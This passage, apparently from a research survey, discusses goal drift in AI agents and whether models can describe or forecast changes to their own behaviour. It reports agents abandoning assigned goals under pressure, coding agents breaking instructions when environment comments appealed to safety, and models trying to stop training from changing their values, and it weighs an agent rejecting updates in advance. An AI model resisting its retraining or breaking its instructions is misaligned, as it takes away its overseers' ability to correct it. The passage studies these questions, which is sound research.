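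The goal-drift experiments provide more direct evidence about what an agent pursues. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents for their goals at the end of the hardest runs, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal that departed from its instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated one that contradicted them. However, the agents' goals came from a prompt, and the models' weights did not change.

Some apparent drift may come from stable preferences, since an agent that gives up an assigned goal for a value it already had hasn't acquired a new preference. Arike and colleagues found that pressure caused the most drift when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents increasingly broke their instructions when comments in their environment appealed to a safety-related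 value.

Evidence about values acquired in training is more limited. Arike and colleagues cite work showing that language models sometimes try to prevent training from changing their values, even when no prompt tells them to. This is consistent with the formal argument for goal preservation. Some models readily reason this way when they learn that training will alter them, while others rarely do.

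### Describing a disposition and forecasting a change

An agent could reject a harmful update in advance if it could forecast what the update would do to it, but an accurate description of its present behavior isn't enough for that. Before the Qwen3-Coder agent built up its memory, it could have correctly said that it would refuse 99 percent of requests for malicious code. As a forecast for three rounds later, that figure would have been 45 points too high. The ignorant agent makes the same mistake when it assumes that it won't change.

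In an early test of whether models can describe themselves, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts in *Looking Inward*. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes the results as some evidence that models have access to facts about themselves that their training data doesn't contain. When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behavior with further training, it still predicted its own responses well. But it made these predictions after the change, so they don't show whether it could have predicted the change beforehand.

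*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models can sometimes describe behavior they learned in training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) quotes one such description, "The code I write is insecure", from a model trained to write insecure code. *Introspection Adapters* calls this ability unreliable without special training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models described themselves as more harmful after harmful training and less harmful after corrective training. These self-descriptions could help people detect a change, but they too came after the change had happened.

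A model can learn a behavior without becoming able to report it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to avoid certain ingredients when describing dishes. The model's compliance rose from 4 to 90 percent, while its score for stating the rules fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

Training a model to predict its own behavior can also change that behavior, according to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). For example, a model might learn to predict that it will agree with a false statement 60 percent of the time, while the same training lowers the true rate to 40 percent. Its prediction would match its old behavior but be 20 points too high for its new behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* therefore recommends measuring the behavior again after training. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved self-prediction in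 several model families, but its tests didn't include the tools, memory and long interactions that self-updating agents use.

Forecasts of an agent's later behavior have so far come mainly from separate prediction methods. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses the training data, the model and the test situation to predict harmful effects, and does significantly better than chance. Researchers have also begun training models to predict how the models' own training will generalize, but haven't yet validated this on cases where the outcome is hard to guess.

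Even a forecast in the right direction can lead to the wrong decision. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a method predicted that a hidden behavior would appear in 23.2 percent of a model's responses after training, and the actual figure was 63.4 percent. An agent that accepted any update with a forecast below 30 percent would have accepted this one. Training and testing a copy would have revealed the higher rate but taken more computing time. For a smaller model on the same task, the forecast took 449 seconds and the training took 2,519.
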